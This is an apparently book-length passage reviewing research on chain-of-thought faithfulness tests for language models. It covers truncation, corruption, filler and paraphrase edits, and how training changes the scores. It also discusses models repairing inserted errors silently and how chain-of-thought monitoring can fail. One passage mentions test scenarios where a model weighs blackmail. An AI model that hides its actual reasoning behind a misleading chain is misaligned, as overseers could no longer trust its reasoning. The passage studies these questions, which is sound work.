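In the example with four options, the model picks at random when it lacks the answer, but real models often pick one letter more than the others. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found this when they repeated the 2023 comparison of model sizes on three families of open models. They measured the share of answers that stay the same with and without a chain of thought, which they call unfaithfulness.

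The smallest model, a 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, gave the same answer 99.6% of the time on ARC-Challenge, although its accuracy was about 24%, roughly chance. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option in the original data is always A, it scored 100% without a chain. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, its accuracy fell to 26%. The model evidently picked A almost every time, with or without a chain.

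To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divide the score by a measure of the letter habit:

normalized score = share of answers unchanged by the chain / share of letters unchanged when the options are shuffled

For the denominator, the model answers both times without a chain. If a model always picks A, the numerator and denominator are both 1, so the normalized score is 1. If it guesses at random among four options, both are 0.25, and the score is again 1. Normalization made a large difference for the smallest models. Pythia's unnormalized scores formed a V shape across model sizes, like the one Lanham and colleagues found, and normalization largely flattened it.

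The normalized score followed accuracy closely. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalized score, compared with 2.5% in the original. Bentham and colleagues conclude that how often a chain changes answers is a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

Some of that correlation comes from the division. A model that knows the right answer still picks it when shuffling the options gives it a new letter, so its denominator is small and its normalized score is large. In the example above, the denominator is 0.25 both before and after training, and the normalized score, which is four times the question-only accuracy in each case, falls from 3.1 to 2.2. The normalization removes the effect of the letter habit but not that of direct knowledge.

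A second version of the experiment avoids the division by showing the options in one order without the chain and another with it. Bentham and colleagues prefer the normalized score because this version changes two things at once, but its results are easier to read. These are the percentages for ARC-Challenge, with the accuracies from the version with different orders:

| Model | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Same answer, same order | Same answer, different order |
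|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | 25.0 | 26.2 | 99.8 | 23.0 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 64.2 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 75.2 |

With different orders, the share of unchanged answers is within about three points of accuracy for all four models. Accuracy alone predicts the scores quite well, accounting for 86% of their variation across all the models and benchmarks.

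This doesn't prove that the accurate models' chains are faithful, since their answers may not depend on what they write. Bentham and colleagues suggest that a capable model may instead have the information from the steps stored in its weights and be able to use it without writing it down. Its chain could then describe the steps correctly even though deleting the chain makes no difference. They propose, but didn't run, an experiment that would find where the model stores the information for each step, disturb those weights, and check whether this harms the answer more than a random disturbance does.

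Their comparison is between different models, so it can't show how training changes a single model's score. For that, we need to score the same model before and after training.

### What happened after ordinary fine-tuning

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made that comparison for models that are now old. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on medical exams (MedQA), commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) or school maths (GSM8K), then tested the fine-tuned models on all three benchmarks and a second set of medical exams (MedMCQA). They wanted to see what ordinary fine-tuning does to reasoning, so they left chains of thought out of the training examples, except for GSM8K, where training on questions and answers alone didn't improve accuracy.

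They then cut the models' chains after 25, 50 and 75% of the steps and counted how often the answer matched the answer after the full chain. A higher match rate means lower sensitivity.

| Model | Match rate before fine-tuning | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Fairly stable however early the cut, on all four benchmarks | Very small |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Lower on GSM8K than on the other three | Small |
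| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Lower on GSM8K than on the other three | Generally higher after training on MedQA or CosmosQA |

Lobo and colleagues interpret the increase for Llama as a decline in faithfulness and suspect overfitting to questions that need little reasoning. The increase also appeared when they varied the number of weights they trained, at least on the medical and commonsense benchmarks.

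Another possible explanation is that training changed what the model can answer without reasoning. Training on questions paired with bare answers gives it practice at answering without a chain of thought, so its early answers should match its final answers more often. Training on GSM8K, which included steps, gives no such practice. But the datasets also differ in subject, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

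Lobo and colleagues measured question-only accuracy, which generally improved for the GPT models, while Llama lost accuracy on GSM8K after training on MedQA or CosmosQA. They don't use these results to adjust the match rates. The same caution applies to their conclusion that GPT-4's chains are less faithful than those of the smaller models, since GPT-4 may know more of the medical answers without reasoning.

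Other results fit the knowledge explanation less well. If Llama had only become better at answering directly, its answers should also have stayed the same more often after paraphrasing. Instead, after training on MedQA or CosmosQA, they changed more often on average. Ley and colleagues also found that training the same Llama model on bare answers raised its truncation score on LogiQA instead of lowering it, so training on answers alone evidently doesn't push sensitivity in one fixed direction.

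The chains also got worse after fine-tuning. In one example, a Llama model trained on CosmosQA has to diagnose a man with a painful eye and blurry vision. It writes ten steps, nearly all of which repeat that his symptoms are serious and need immediate attention, and then picks herpes zoster keratitis. Cutting that chain in half removes no information, so we would expect the model to give the same answer. A low faithfulness score would be fair in this case, because the chain doesn't explain the answer. The chain from before fine-tuning looks much more sensible, but it argues for herpes simplex keratitis, a separate option, and the model still picks herpes zoster.

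### The same answers, held more confidently

Graded scores have a further problem, because they also depend on how confident the model is. Suppose a question has two options. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 with the chain and 0.40 without it, so the answer flips when the chain is gone. The log-probability drop is

log 0.80 − log 0.40 = 0.69

Now suppose training doubles the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. With two options, this squares the odds. Odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and odds of 2 to 3 become 4 to 9. The probabilities are now 0.94 and 0.31, and the drop is

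log 0.94 − log 0.31 = 1.12

After training, the model still prefers the same option in each condition, so the same answers flip, but the graded score has risen by more than 60%. Counting changed answers avoids this problem only if the tester always takes the most likely option. If the tester instead samples one answer with the chain and one without, the chance that the two answers differ also rises, from 56% to 67%.

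More confidence doesn't always mean a higher score:

| Probability with chain → without | Drop | Same, with doubled logits | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 → 0.31 | 1.12 |
| 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.94 → 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.997 → 0.988 | 0.01 |

If the model strongly favours its answer with or without its chain of thought, extra confidence pushes both probabilities towards 1, and the drop from removing the chain shrinks. The average drop over a benchmark can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many answers the model no longer favours without its chain.

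This gives a rough way to judge some of the gains from LIFT, which Swaroop and colleagues measured as log-probability drops. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's average drop under truncation was 3.95 for the baseline and 5.32 after LIFT. When drops are that large, they grow roughly in proportion to the logits, so making the logits about a third larger could produce the whole difference. Swaroop and colleagues don't report whether confidence changed.

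On the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA, confidence is a much less likely explanation. With two options, doubling the logits can't make any drop more than about 2.4 times as large. With the later steps held fixed, Mistral's average drop rose from 0.03 to 0.29. To produce that rise, a uniform change in confidence would have to make the logits at least five times larger. Something else must account for most of the gain, though it needn't be better use of the reasoning.

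### Measures that got the order wrong

Jia and colleagues encountered both problems with their own measures. When they compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, one necessity score was higher for DeepSeek, although Qwen's chains disclosed the hint's influence more often.

That score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities with the chain in view and with the chain hidden. It averages the log-probability difference over all the options, weighted by their probabilities with the chain:

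D = Σ p(a | P, C) × log [p(a | P, C) / p(a | P)]

P is the prompt and C is the chain. Jia and colleagues infer from the reversed ranking that the measure is biased and shouldn't be used alone to decide which model is more faithful.

They don't establish where the bias comes from. Besides the hint that remains in the prompt, confidence could contribute, because the divergence is even more sensitive to confidence than the log-probability drop is. In the two-option example, doubling the logits raises the divergence D from 0.33 to 0.91.

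Jia and colleagues themselves describe the question-only problem for a variant of the measure in which an outside reference model reads the prompt and chain. If the reference model can solve the task from the prompt alone, hiding the chain hardly changes its answer, even if the tested model relied on the chain completely. If it can't, hiding the chain may change its answer a lot, even if the tested model wrote the chain after settling on an answer.

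They found the confidence problem in a related measure, which hides the prompt instead of the chain to detect shortcuts from the prompt to the answer. They applied it to a model trained with reinforcement learning to repair buggy code. Such training often leaves a model nearly certain of its answers. The measure depended strongly on the model's certainty, but didn't simply rise or fall with it. Large values could partly reflect the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions. Comparisons that hide the chain use the same formula, so they could be unstable for the same reason.

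Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients, which show how much the loss on the answer would change if one slightly altered the model's internal representation of each input token. Their gradient measure of necessity is the chain's share of the total:

share = (sum of gradient sizes over the chain) / (sum over prompt, chain and answer)

Taking a share removes much of the confidence problem because, with two options and a single answer token, doubling the logits changes every token's gradient by the same factor, which cancels out in the share. The measure also varied more smoothly with certainty in the code experiment, and it ranked Qwen above DeepSeek, which matches how often each model disclosed the hint's influence. That match is weak support, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. Gradients also describe the effect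 of very small changes, which may differ from the effect of removing a whole step.

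## When training changes how the model reacts to edited text

Truncation only removes text, while a corruption test adds a sentence that the model did not write and that is usually wrong. The corruption score therefore also depends on how the model handles mistakes, and training can change this without changing how the model uses its own correct steps.

### Three reactions to one wrong number

In the problem about Janet's ducks, the correct chain has her selling 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs at $2 each and making $18. Suppose a tester changes the first sum to 16 − 3 − 4 = 11. The model may carry the error through, repair it, or lose the thread:

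| Reaction | What the model writes if it continues from the edit | Answer after that | Answer if the tester keeps the old later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the error through | "She makes 11 × 2 = 22 dollars." | 22 | 22 if it recalculates from the 11, 18 if it reads the last lines |
| Repairs it | "Wait, 16 − 3 − 4 is 9, so she makes 18 dollars." | 18 | 18 |
| Loses the thread | "She eats three of the 11, and 8 × 2 = 16." | 16 | Probably 18, possibly a stray number such as 11 |

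Testers are looking for the first reaction. The rest of the argument turns 11 eggs into $22, so an answer of 22 suggests that the model used the altered number. An answer of 16 also counts as a change, but nothing in the chain implies it. If the model repairs the mistake, that counts as no change, even though finding the mistake takes close reading, as with the imagined model that corrected the triangle's hypotenuse.

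Suppose a model follows the error in 20 of 100 edited chains, repairs it in 70 and becomes incoherent in 10. If it rewrites the later steps, its corruption score is 30%. If training halves the number of repairs, the score rises to 65%, whether the 35 chains it no longer repairs follow the error or become incoherent.

### How often models follow, repair or ignore an error

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* measures these reactions by altering one step of a chain that led to a correct answer, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. It distinguishes error propagation, open correction and silent bypass, in which the model goes on reasoning correctly without mentioning the error. These are the percentages of continuations classed as error propagation:

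| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (exams) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed hard tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama propagate more errors on tasks that are harder for them. When all the edits changed numbers, Gemma's propagation rate was 3.9% on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task.

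The first category could include continuations that didn't follow the inserted error, because its main criterion was a wrong final answer, which a model could also reach by losing track of the problem. But continuations in this category reused more of the inserted wording than silent bypasses did, which suggests that many of them followed the error. The distinction between open correction and silent bypass is much less certain. Depending on its instructions, the language model that sorted the continuations classified between 4% and 89% of Gemma's remaining ones as silent bypasses.

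*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) has a similar limitation. It introduces a test set of 100 maths problems, each with an opening step that contains one subtle error, and treats a wrong final answer as a sign that the model followed the error.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a study from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) changed numbers in the reasoning that the open model GPT-OSS-20B writes when adding three-digit numbers, then labelled 60 of its continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73% of them and followed it to a wrong sum in 3%. In 10%, it invented extra steps to accommodate the error, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325 when the 500 had been inserted. In the remaining 13%, it carried the error to a wrong total and then stated the right one. The 60 continuations came from only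 five additions, but a language model labelled all 3,072 continuations and also found mostly corrections (67%) and few followed errors (12%). A test that counted changed answers would give GPT-OSS-20B a very low score, although it plainly responded to the altered text most of the time.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, count a recovery from an error as faithful if the model repairs the error openly and unfaithful if it does so silently. They added either 1 or 101 to a number in a maths solution, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B all recovered more often from the larger error. The increase came from open repairs in GPT-4, but mainly from silent repairs in the other two models. A larger error can therefore lower the corruption score while making the reasoning more transparent in one model and less transparent in another.

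Silent repair may be much rarer when nobody edits the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding it in unedited reasoning only where the model had probably seen the problem in training. But Yee and colleagues found similar behaviour in a sample of errors that their older models had made themselves.

### Training can add repairs or remove them

Whether a model repairs an error depends partly on habits that training can change. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle the same error in their own output and in text from someone else. They often correct the error in someone else's text but not in their own, and models trained on few examples of error correction rarely write words like "Wait" after their own mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind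 spot rate of 64.5% across 14 open models, and says that adding "Wait" after the error reduces it by 89.3%. The models could evidently repair the error but didn't. A corruption test places its error in the model's own output, so a model with this blind spot would score high on intervention sensitivity because it failed to check its work.

Reinforcement learning can teach models to check their reasoning. *Spectral Origins* cites work in which reinforcement learning gave models usable self-correction, while supervised fine-tuning did not. Models trained this way, or trained to imitate a model that was, recover well from most edits. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* tests nine such models by editing their own correct chains of thought, for example by inserting errors, random characters or unrelated text. Most models still solved nearly all the problems,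 but every model could already solve them, which makes recovery easier.

In one experiment in that paper, the researchers edited a chain 30% of the way through and then had a different model continue it. On 97% of the problems, QwQ-32B usually reached the right answer when it continued a 1.5-billion-parameter model's chain. When the small model continued QwQ's chain, the figure was 67%, about the same as with its own chain. So the reaction to an edit depended mostly on the model that continued the chain, and hardly at all on the one that wrote it.

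Training could also suppress repair. In unedited chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, and the share rose sharply after most edits. When another model paraphrased the chain so far, the share fell to about 7%. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style and solved fewer problems. Fine-tuning on chains without expressions of doubt could plausibly have a similar effect. LIFT's filter, which discards repaired chains, could discourage repair more directly and so raise corruption scores.

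A model that loses track of the problem needs a different remedy from one that follows an error. On logic problems, adding "Wait" early in the chain raised the recovery rate by about 21 percentage points when the edit was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) finds that models can identify an unhelpful thought when asked but struggle to recover when it appears in their own thinking. Larger models were more easily distracted by short irrelevant thoughts. This adds to the suspicion that LIFT's scores partly reflect distraction by irrelevant facts.

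The distilled DeepSeek model's low propagation rates in the table above fit the idea that reasoning training encourages repair, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* attributes them to reinforcement learning. But distillation is a form of fine-tuning, and there is no matching version of the model from before distillation to compare it with. The edits were also made in the explanation the model writes after its main thinking, when it may already have worked out the answer.

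### Edits to thinking drafts

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring rule that gives credit for repair. It tests reasoning models that write a long thinking draft and then an answer, usually with a short explanation. The questions come from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the global facts section of MMLU. The drafts come from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and the tested models themselves.

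The test inserts a false restatement of the answer options into the draft. In one version, every option moves to the next letter, so the text of A appears under B. In the other, the option the model originally chose contains a mistake. The model then continues the draft, and a language model judges whether it openly corrected the restatement. The tested model passes if it corrected the restatement and kept its conclusion, or if it followed the restatement and changed its conclusion to match.

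When the edit shifts the letters, a model that follows it must choose one particular letter, which a confused model would do only by luck. But choosing anything other than the damaged option counts as following that edit, so a confused model can appear to reason faithfully.

Xiong and colleagues also edit the point between draft and answer. They either add an abrupt new conclusion to the draft or have GPT-4o-mini write a plausible argument for a different option. Consistency is how often the final answer matches the new conclusion. Reliance is how often the model gives the same answer whether or not it may write an explanation first. These are the average percentages on drafts from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, with GPQA before the slash and MMLU after it:

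| Model | Passes within the draft | Reliance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.5 / 57.2 | 48.7 / 80.3 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.1 / 49.2 | 68.2 / 78.4 | 43.5 / 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 55.0 / 64.8 | 71.2 / 93.1 | 46.4 / 64.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.8 / 68.0 | 67.1 / 94.5 | 40.8 / 81.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1 / 65.6 | 83.8 / 85.6 | 19.5 / 13.4 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 55.9 / 68.2 | 66.8 / 78.1 | 29.9 / 49.6 |

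The wording of an edit made a large difference within the draft. QwQ passed 40% of the time on GPQA when Xiong and colleagues presented the shifted letters as an ordinary next step, and 69% of the time when they presented the same shift as backtracking.

The last model in the table is the fourth model after further reinforcement learning, so we can compare results before and after that training. The pass rate within the draft hardly changed, perhaps because the fourth model had already learnt to check its work when it was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. But consistency fell by 11 points on GPQA and 32 on MMLU. Xiong and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthened the model's hidden computation at the answer stage and made the draft less influential.

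Another possible reason is that the trained model judges the draft as a whole. If pages of reasoning support B and one unsupported sentence at the end says C, a careful reader would answer B, and the consistency score would count that as a failure. Abrupt endings can't be the only cause, because consistency also fell from 90% to 59% on MMLU when the new conclusion came with a plausible argument. The drop also doesn't depend on the model writing out a correction, since consistency fell from 92% to 60% when it had to answer such drafts immediately. But even a plausible ending contradicts the rest of the draft, so the result fits both explanations. Either way, further training can lower one score for reacting to edits by 32 points while leaving another almost unchanged.

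### The same argument, a different truncation curve

Truncation tests avoid inserted errors, but training can change their scores by changing how the model lays out an argument. Suppose a model never gives its final answer before step k of an n-step chain and always gives it from then on. Using the straight-line rule of Lanham and colleagues, the area over the curve is

area = (k − ½) / n

The table applies this to four ways of writing Janet's chain:

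| Version of the chain | Steps (n) | Step that gives 18 (k) | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Two sentences at the start restate the question | 5 | 4 | 0.70 |
| Three sentences at the end check the result | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Both sums are in one sentence | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The model needs the same two sums every time, but its truncation score falls if training teaches it to check its result at the end and rises if training teaches it to begin with a long restatement. Computing a separate area for each chain length doesn't remove the effect, because the padded chain is then grouped with the five-step chains.

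The all-or-nothing jump in this example is fairly realistic. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) plots the probability of an early answer at successive points in the chain. The average rises steadily, but in individual chains the probability mostly jumps at one point. A smooth average curve can therefore come from many chains that each jump once, and the area depends on where the jumps occur.

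Researchers also divide chains of thought into steps in different ways. Lanham and colleagues split them into sentences, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark the steps, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* splits at blank lines and measures position in characters. Training that changes only a model's punctuation or paragraph breaks could therefore change its score under some of these rules but not others.

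Length also affects corruption tests. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 20% of edits led to a wrong answer when one or two steps remained, and 41% did when nine or more remained. This may be partly because harder problems have longer chains. But extra text doesn't necessarily hurt the reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted unnecessary steps into maths solutions, which lowered accuracy by only 0 to 6%, while arithmetic errors lowered small models' accuracy by 50 to 60%.

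### When the edit changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues point out that an edit can make the model stop using a step it would normally use, which is a more basic problem than how to interpret the model's reaction.

One of their chains reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model's next sum was 641. Across 256 additions, the model followed this kind of edit only 21% of the time, which suggests it mostly ignores the previous step.

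Kang and colleagues then repeated the test while controlling the model's attention pattern, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They recorded patterns from unedited chains for 20 other additions and forced the model to use them while it read the edited chains. The model now followed the edit 73% of the time. With patterns from edited chains, the rate was 15%, so borrowing a pattern from another problem doesn't explain the increase. They conclude that the model detects the edit and shifts its attention away from the altered number, and that the ordinary test therefore underestimates how much the model normally relies on the step.

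A simpler experiment suggests that a mismatch between repeated numbers triggers the shift. The chain contains 511 twice, so changing only the second one makes the two disagree. When Kang and colleagues changed both, the model followed the edit every time. The chain also states the total twice before the model answers. Changing only the last statement never changed the answer, while changing both did so 99% of the time. A duplicated number can thus make a step look unimportant even though the model uses it. Yee and colleagues had found a related pattern in GPT-4, which recovered least often when they changed a calculated number in two places.

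The evidence for a change of mechanism comes mainly from one kind of step in one model doing simple addition. At one other step, where the model copies the final total, forcing it to use attention patterns from unedited chains made it follow the edit less often than in the ordinary test. Forcing an attention pattern may also disturb the model in other ways.

Even so, the result is a serious problem for corruption tests that change one number and leave a contradiction in the text, because a low score on such a test is weak evidence that the model ignores the step. Changing every copy of the number avoids the most obvious contradiction but leaves the false sum 111 + 400 = 611.

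Truncation is less prone to this problem because it adds nothing false for the model to detect. It may still change how the model reaches its answer, since a model that would have used the missing steps has to guess or work from the question instead. This matters more for claims about how the model uses a complete chain than for the claim that it can't reach its answer without the chain. The filler test has the same limitation, and a row of dots is also an obvious sign that something is wrong.

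Another approach is to use edits that the model could have written itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences sampled from the model at that point in the chain, and kept only if they had the right meaning, had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The model more often ignored or quickly overrode the handwritten sentences. These decisions had no single correct answer, so the difference may not be as large in arithmetic.

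Training can change how a model reacts to artificial text. If that reaction stayed the same, comparing the model before and after training might still be informative, because the test would underestimate dependence both times. But training might also stop the model from detecting altered numbers. GPT-OSS-20B went from following 21% of edits to following 73% with borrowed attention patterns, and a trained model might show the same rise while using its unedited steps exactly as before. Training on edited chains could have this effect by making such edits familiar. This may have happened with LIFT, which uses the same corpus of foreign facts for training and evaluation.

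## Whether a gain on one test carries over to others

LIFT never trains on truncated chains, yet its truncation scores rose, which is some evidence that the models learnt more than a reaction to foreign facts. A wider check would train a model to do better on one of the truncation, corruption, filler and paraphrase tests, then measure it on the others. If all four tests measure the same property, the other scores should improve too. A gain on the trained test alone more likely comes from something specific to that test.

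Sun and colleagues built a framework called FaithMATE and used it to train models on one test at a time and score them on the others, including a test that edits the model's weights instead of its chain of thought.

### How FaithMATE works

They used three open models, Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and two multiple-choice benchmarks, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). For each question, they sampled 40 chains of thought from the model, scored all of them on one test, and selected the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring chains. They then trained the model either with supervised fine-tuning, to imitate the highest-scoring chain, or with direct preference optimization (DPO), to make that chain more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. Unlike LIFT, neither method trains on edited chains.

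The four tests that edit the chain measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. A larger fall counts as better on the truncation, corruption and filler tests, but the ideal score on the paraphrase test is 0. A fifth measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the chain, and checks whether the two patterns match. It takes about five minutes per question, so Sun and colleagues used it only for evaluation.

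The sixth is the parametric test, which works as follows:

1. Split the chain into steps.
2. Train a copy of the model to make the content words of one step less likely, while keeping its predictions on steps from other chains close to the original.
3. Ask the question again and check whether the answer has changed.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for every other step.

The score is the share of steps whose unlearning changed the answer. If r is the step's current probability divided by its original one, the unlearning loss for that step is

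(2 / β) × log(1 + r^β), with β = 0.1

At the start r is 1 and the loss is about 13.9. Once the step has become 1,000 times less likely, the loss is about 8.1.

One question is about an oak tree growing next to a sidewalk, and the chain says its roots might crack the concrete. Unlearning this step should weaken the connection between roots and cracked concrete in the weights. If the model then picks a different option, the test counts the step as one the answer relied on.

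The parametric test addresses a weakness of the text edits. If a model ignores its written chain but uses the same facts internally, editing the text won't change the answer, but unlearning the facts may. However, the test can't detect influences that the chain leaves out. Sun and colleagues also avoided maths because numbers and operators recur in every calculation, so unlearning them could damage arithmetic in general. On OpenBookQA, their example prompts include the relevant fact, so the model may be able to read what it has unlearnt.

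### What carried over

Each cell in this table covers 12 cases (three models, two training methods and two benchmarks) and gives the number in which the score improved:

| Trained on | Truncation | Corruption | Filler | Paraphrase | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Corruption | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Filler | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
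| Parametric | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 |

Training improved the score it targeted in 55 of 60 cases. Training on one of the four tests that edit the chain also improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If improvements and declines were equally likely, we would expect about 36 improvements on each dataset. So there is some transfer, though the 72 cases are not independent because each trained model supplies three of them.

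Gains carried over most consistently between truncation and filler, with improvements in 20 of 24 cases. But these two tests are hardly separate measurements. On LogiQA, the untrained models score almost the same on both (e.g. 0.677 and 0.675 for Gemma), although truncation removes a third of the chain and filler replaces all of it. Both remove the end of the chain, which usually states the answer, and this may mostly determine the score.

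Transfer to the paraphrase test was much less consistent. Training on truncation, corruption or filler improved the paraphrase score in 19 of 36 cases. Training on corruption worsened it in 8 of 12 cases, with all six on OpenBookQA getting worse and two of six on LogiQA.

Llama3.1-8B, trained with DPO on the corruption test for OpenBookQA, shows what this looks like in a single model:

| Test | Before | After | Detectable change? |
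|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption (trained) | 0.097 | 0.191 | Yes, better |
| Truncation | 0.121 | 0.119 | No |
| Filler | 0.155 | 0.163 | No |
| Paraphrase (ideal is 0) | −0.022 | −0.038 | Yes, worse |

The last column uses confidence intervals that Sun and colleagues computed by resampling the test questions. The corruption score nearly doubled, but how much the model depended on having its chain did not measurably change. A group could report a large gain in faithfulness if it published only the first row, but would have to report a loss if it published only the last.

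### Sensitivity and invariance

A model scores well on the paraphrase test by keeping its answer (invariance) and on the other three tests by changing it (sensitivity). A model that follows the meaning of its chain would do well on all four, but one that has simply become easier to disturb would improve on the three sensitivity tests and do worse on the paraphrase test.

Sun and colleagues saw this tension clearly when they merged models by adding together the weight changes from two training runs. Merging the Llama models trained on truncation and filler produced a truncation score of 0.376, compared with 0.121 before training and 0.148 and 0.167 for the two models separately. The paraphrase score moved from −0.022 to −0.040. In all 18 merged models, across three base models, the paraphrase score was further from 0 than before any training, even when one of the two merged models had been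 trained on paraphrase.

Sensitivity and invariance do not always conflict, however. Training on the paraphrase test improved the three sensitivity scores in 26 of 36 cases. Training Llama to imitate the chains that scored best on paraphrase for OpenBookQA detectably improved its results on all four text edits and on the parametric test. Sun and colleagues suggest that invariance supports sensitivity, while training for sensitivity can damage invariance. That would explain why gains transfer better from paraphrase to sensitivity than the other way, but they didn't test the explanation separately. A rise in sensitivity is more convincing when the paraphrase score holds steady or improves, because general fragility would worsen that score.

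### Evidence for a common property

The parametric test provides the best evidence that the tests have something in common. Training on one of the four text edits improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler test produced about 83% of the gain from training directly on the parametric score, though training on the corruption test produced only about a fifth.

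The tests also select the same chain more often than chance would predict. Two unrelated tests that each picked one chain out of 40 would agree on about 2.5% of questions, but the parametric test agreed with each of the text edits on 15 to 25%. Because the parametric test changes the model's weights and not the text, a quirk in how the model reads edited text can't easily explain this agreement.

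The counts give little support to Sun and colleagues' conclusion that parametric faithfulness is the more dependable training target because its gains carry over more consistently. Training on the parametric test improved the other scores in 48 of 60 cases (80%), compared with 83% for transfer in the opposite direction. The 80% figure counts CC-SHAP and includes the Llama model that imitated the best chains, which Sun and colleagues leave out for LogiQA because it did exceptionally badly on the text edits.

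### How large the gains are

Most of these gains are small. Averaged over all measures, scores rose by 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with supervised fine-tuning. For a text edit, a gain of 0.02 means the edit removes two more percentage points of the original answer's probability. On OpenBookQA, training on truncation raised the other three text-edit scores by an average of only 0.004. Training on a text edit raised the parametric test score by at most 0.04 on average, which means one more step in 25 changes the answer when the model unlearns it.

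Counting improved cases treats a rise of 0.0001 the same as one of 0.1. Still, most changes are larger than the noise from the choice of test questions. Of 50 changes for Llama on OpenBookQA, 37 were detectable gains, 7 were indistinguishable from zero, and 6 were detectable losses, all on the paraphrase test. The intervals behind these counts don't measure how much the scores would vary if Sun and colleagues trained the same model again.

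Some of the gains may also have little to do with which test selected the chains. When Llama learnt by imitation on OpenBookQA, its truncation score rose by 0.050 after training on truncation, 0.050 after corruption, 0.048 after filler and 0.063 after paraphrase. If selecting chains by their truncation score had caused the first gain, it is odd that selecting them by paraphrase raised the score more. Llama might have gained about as much by imitating almost any of its own chains. Ley and colleagues included a control that trained on unselected chains, and it produced most of their largest gain. Sun and colleagues report no such control. The objection applies less to DPO, whose results varied more with the target test.

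They write that faithfulness has no gold standard, and that they measure how far the tests agree under training without verifying that any of them is valid. They do not claim that higher scores mean better explanations.

### How one change can raise several scores

Agreement between tests is weak evidence of validity if something other than faithfulness affects them all. Suppose a gain on test i is a_i F + b_i C plus independent noise, where F is the change in faithfulness and C is some unrelated change. If F and C vary independently, the covariance between the gains on tests 1 and 2 is

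a₁a₂ Var(F) + b₁b₂ Var(C)

The second term can be large even if a₁ and a₂ are zero, so two test scores can rise together when neither depends on faithfulness.

In FaithMATE, an obvious candidate for C is the probability of the answer after the intact chain, which all four text-edit scores use as their baseline. Suppose this probability is 0.80, and that it falls to 0.70 after truncation, 0.72 after corruption and 0.68 with dots. The scores are the drops, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12. If training raises the baseline to 0.90 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the scores become 0.20, 0.18 and 0.22. All three roughly double, even though the model answers the same way after each edit as it did before training.

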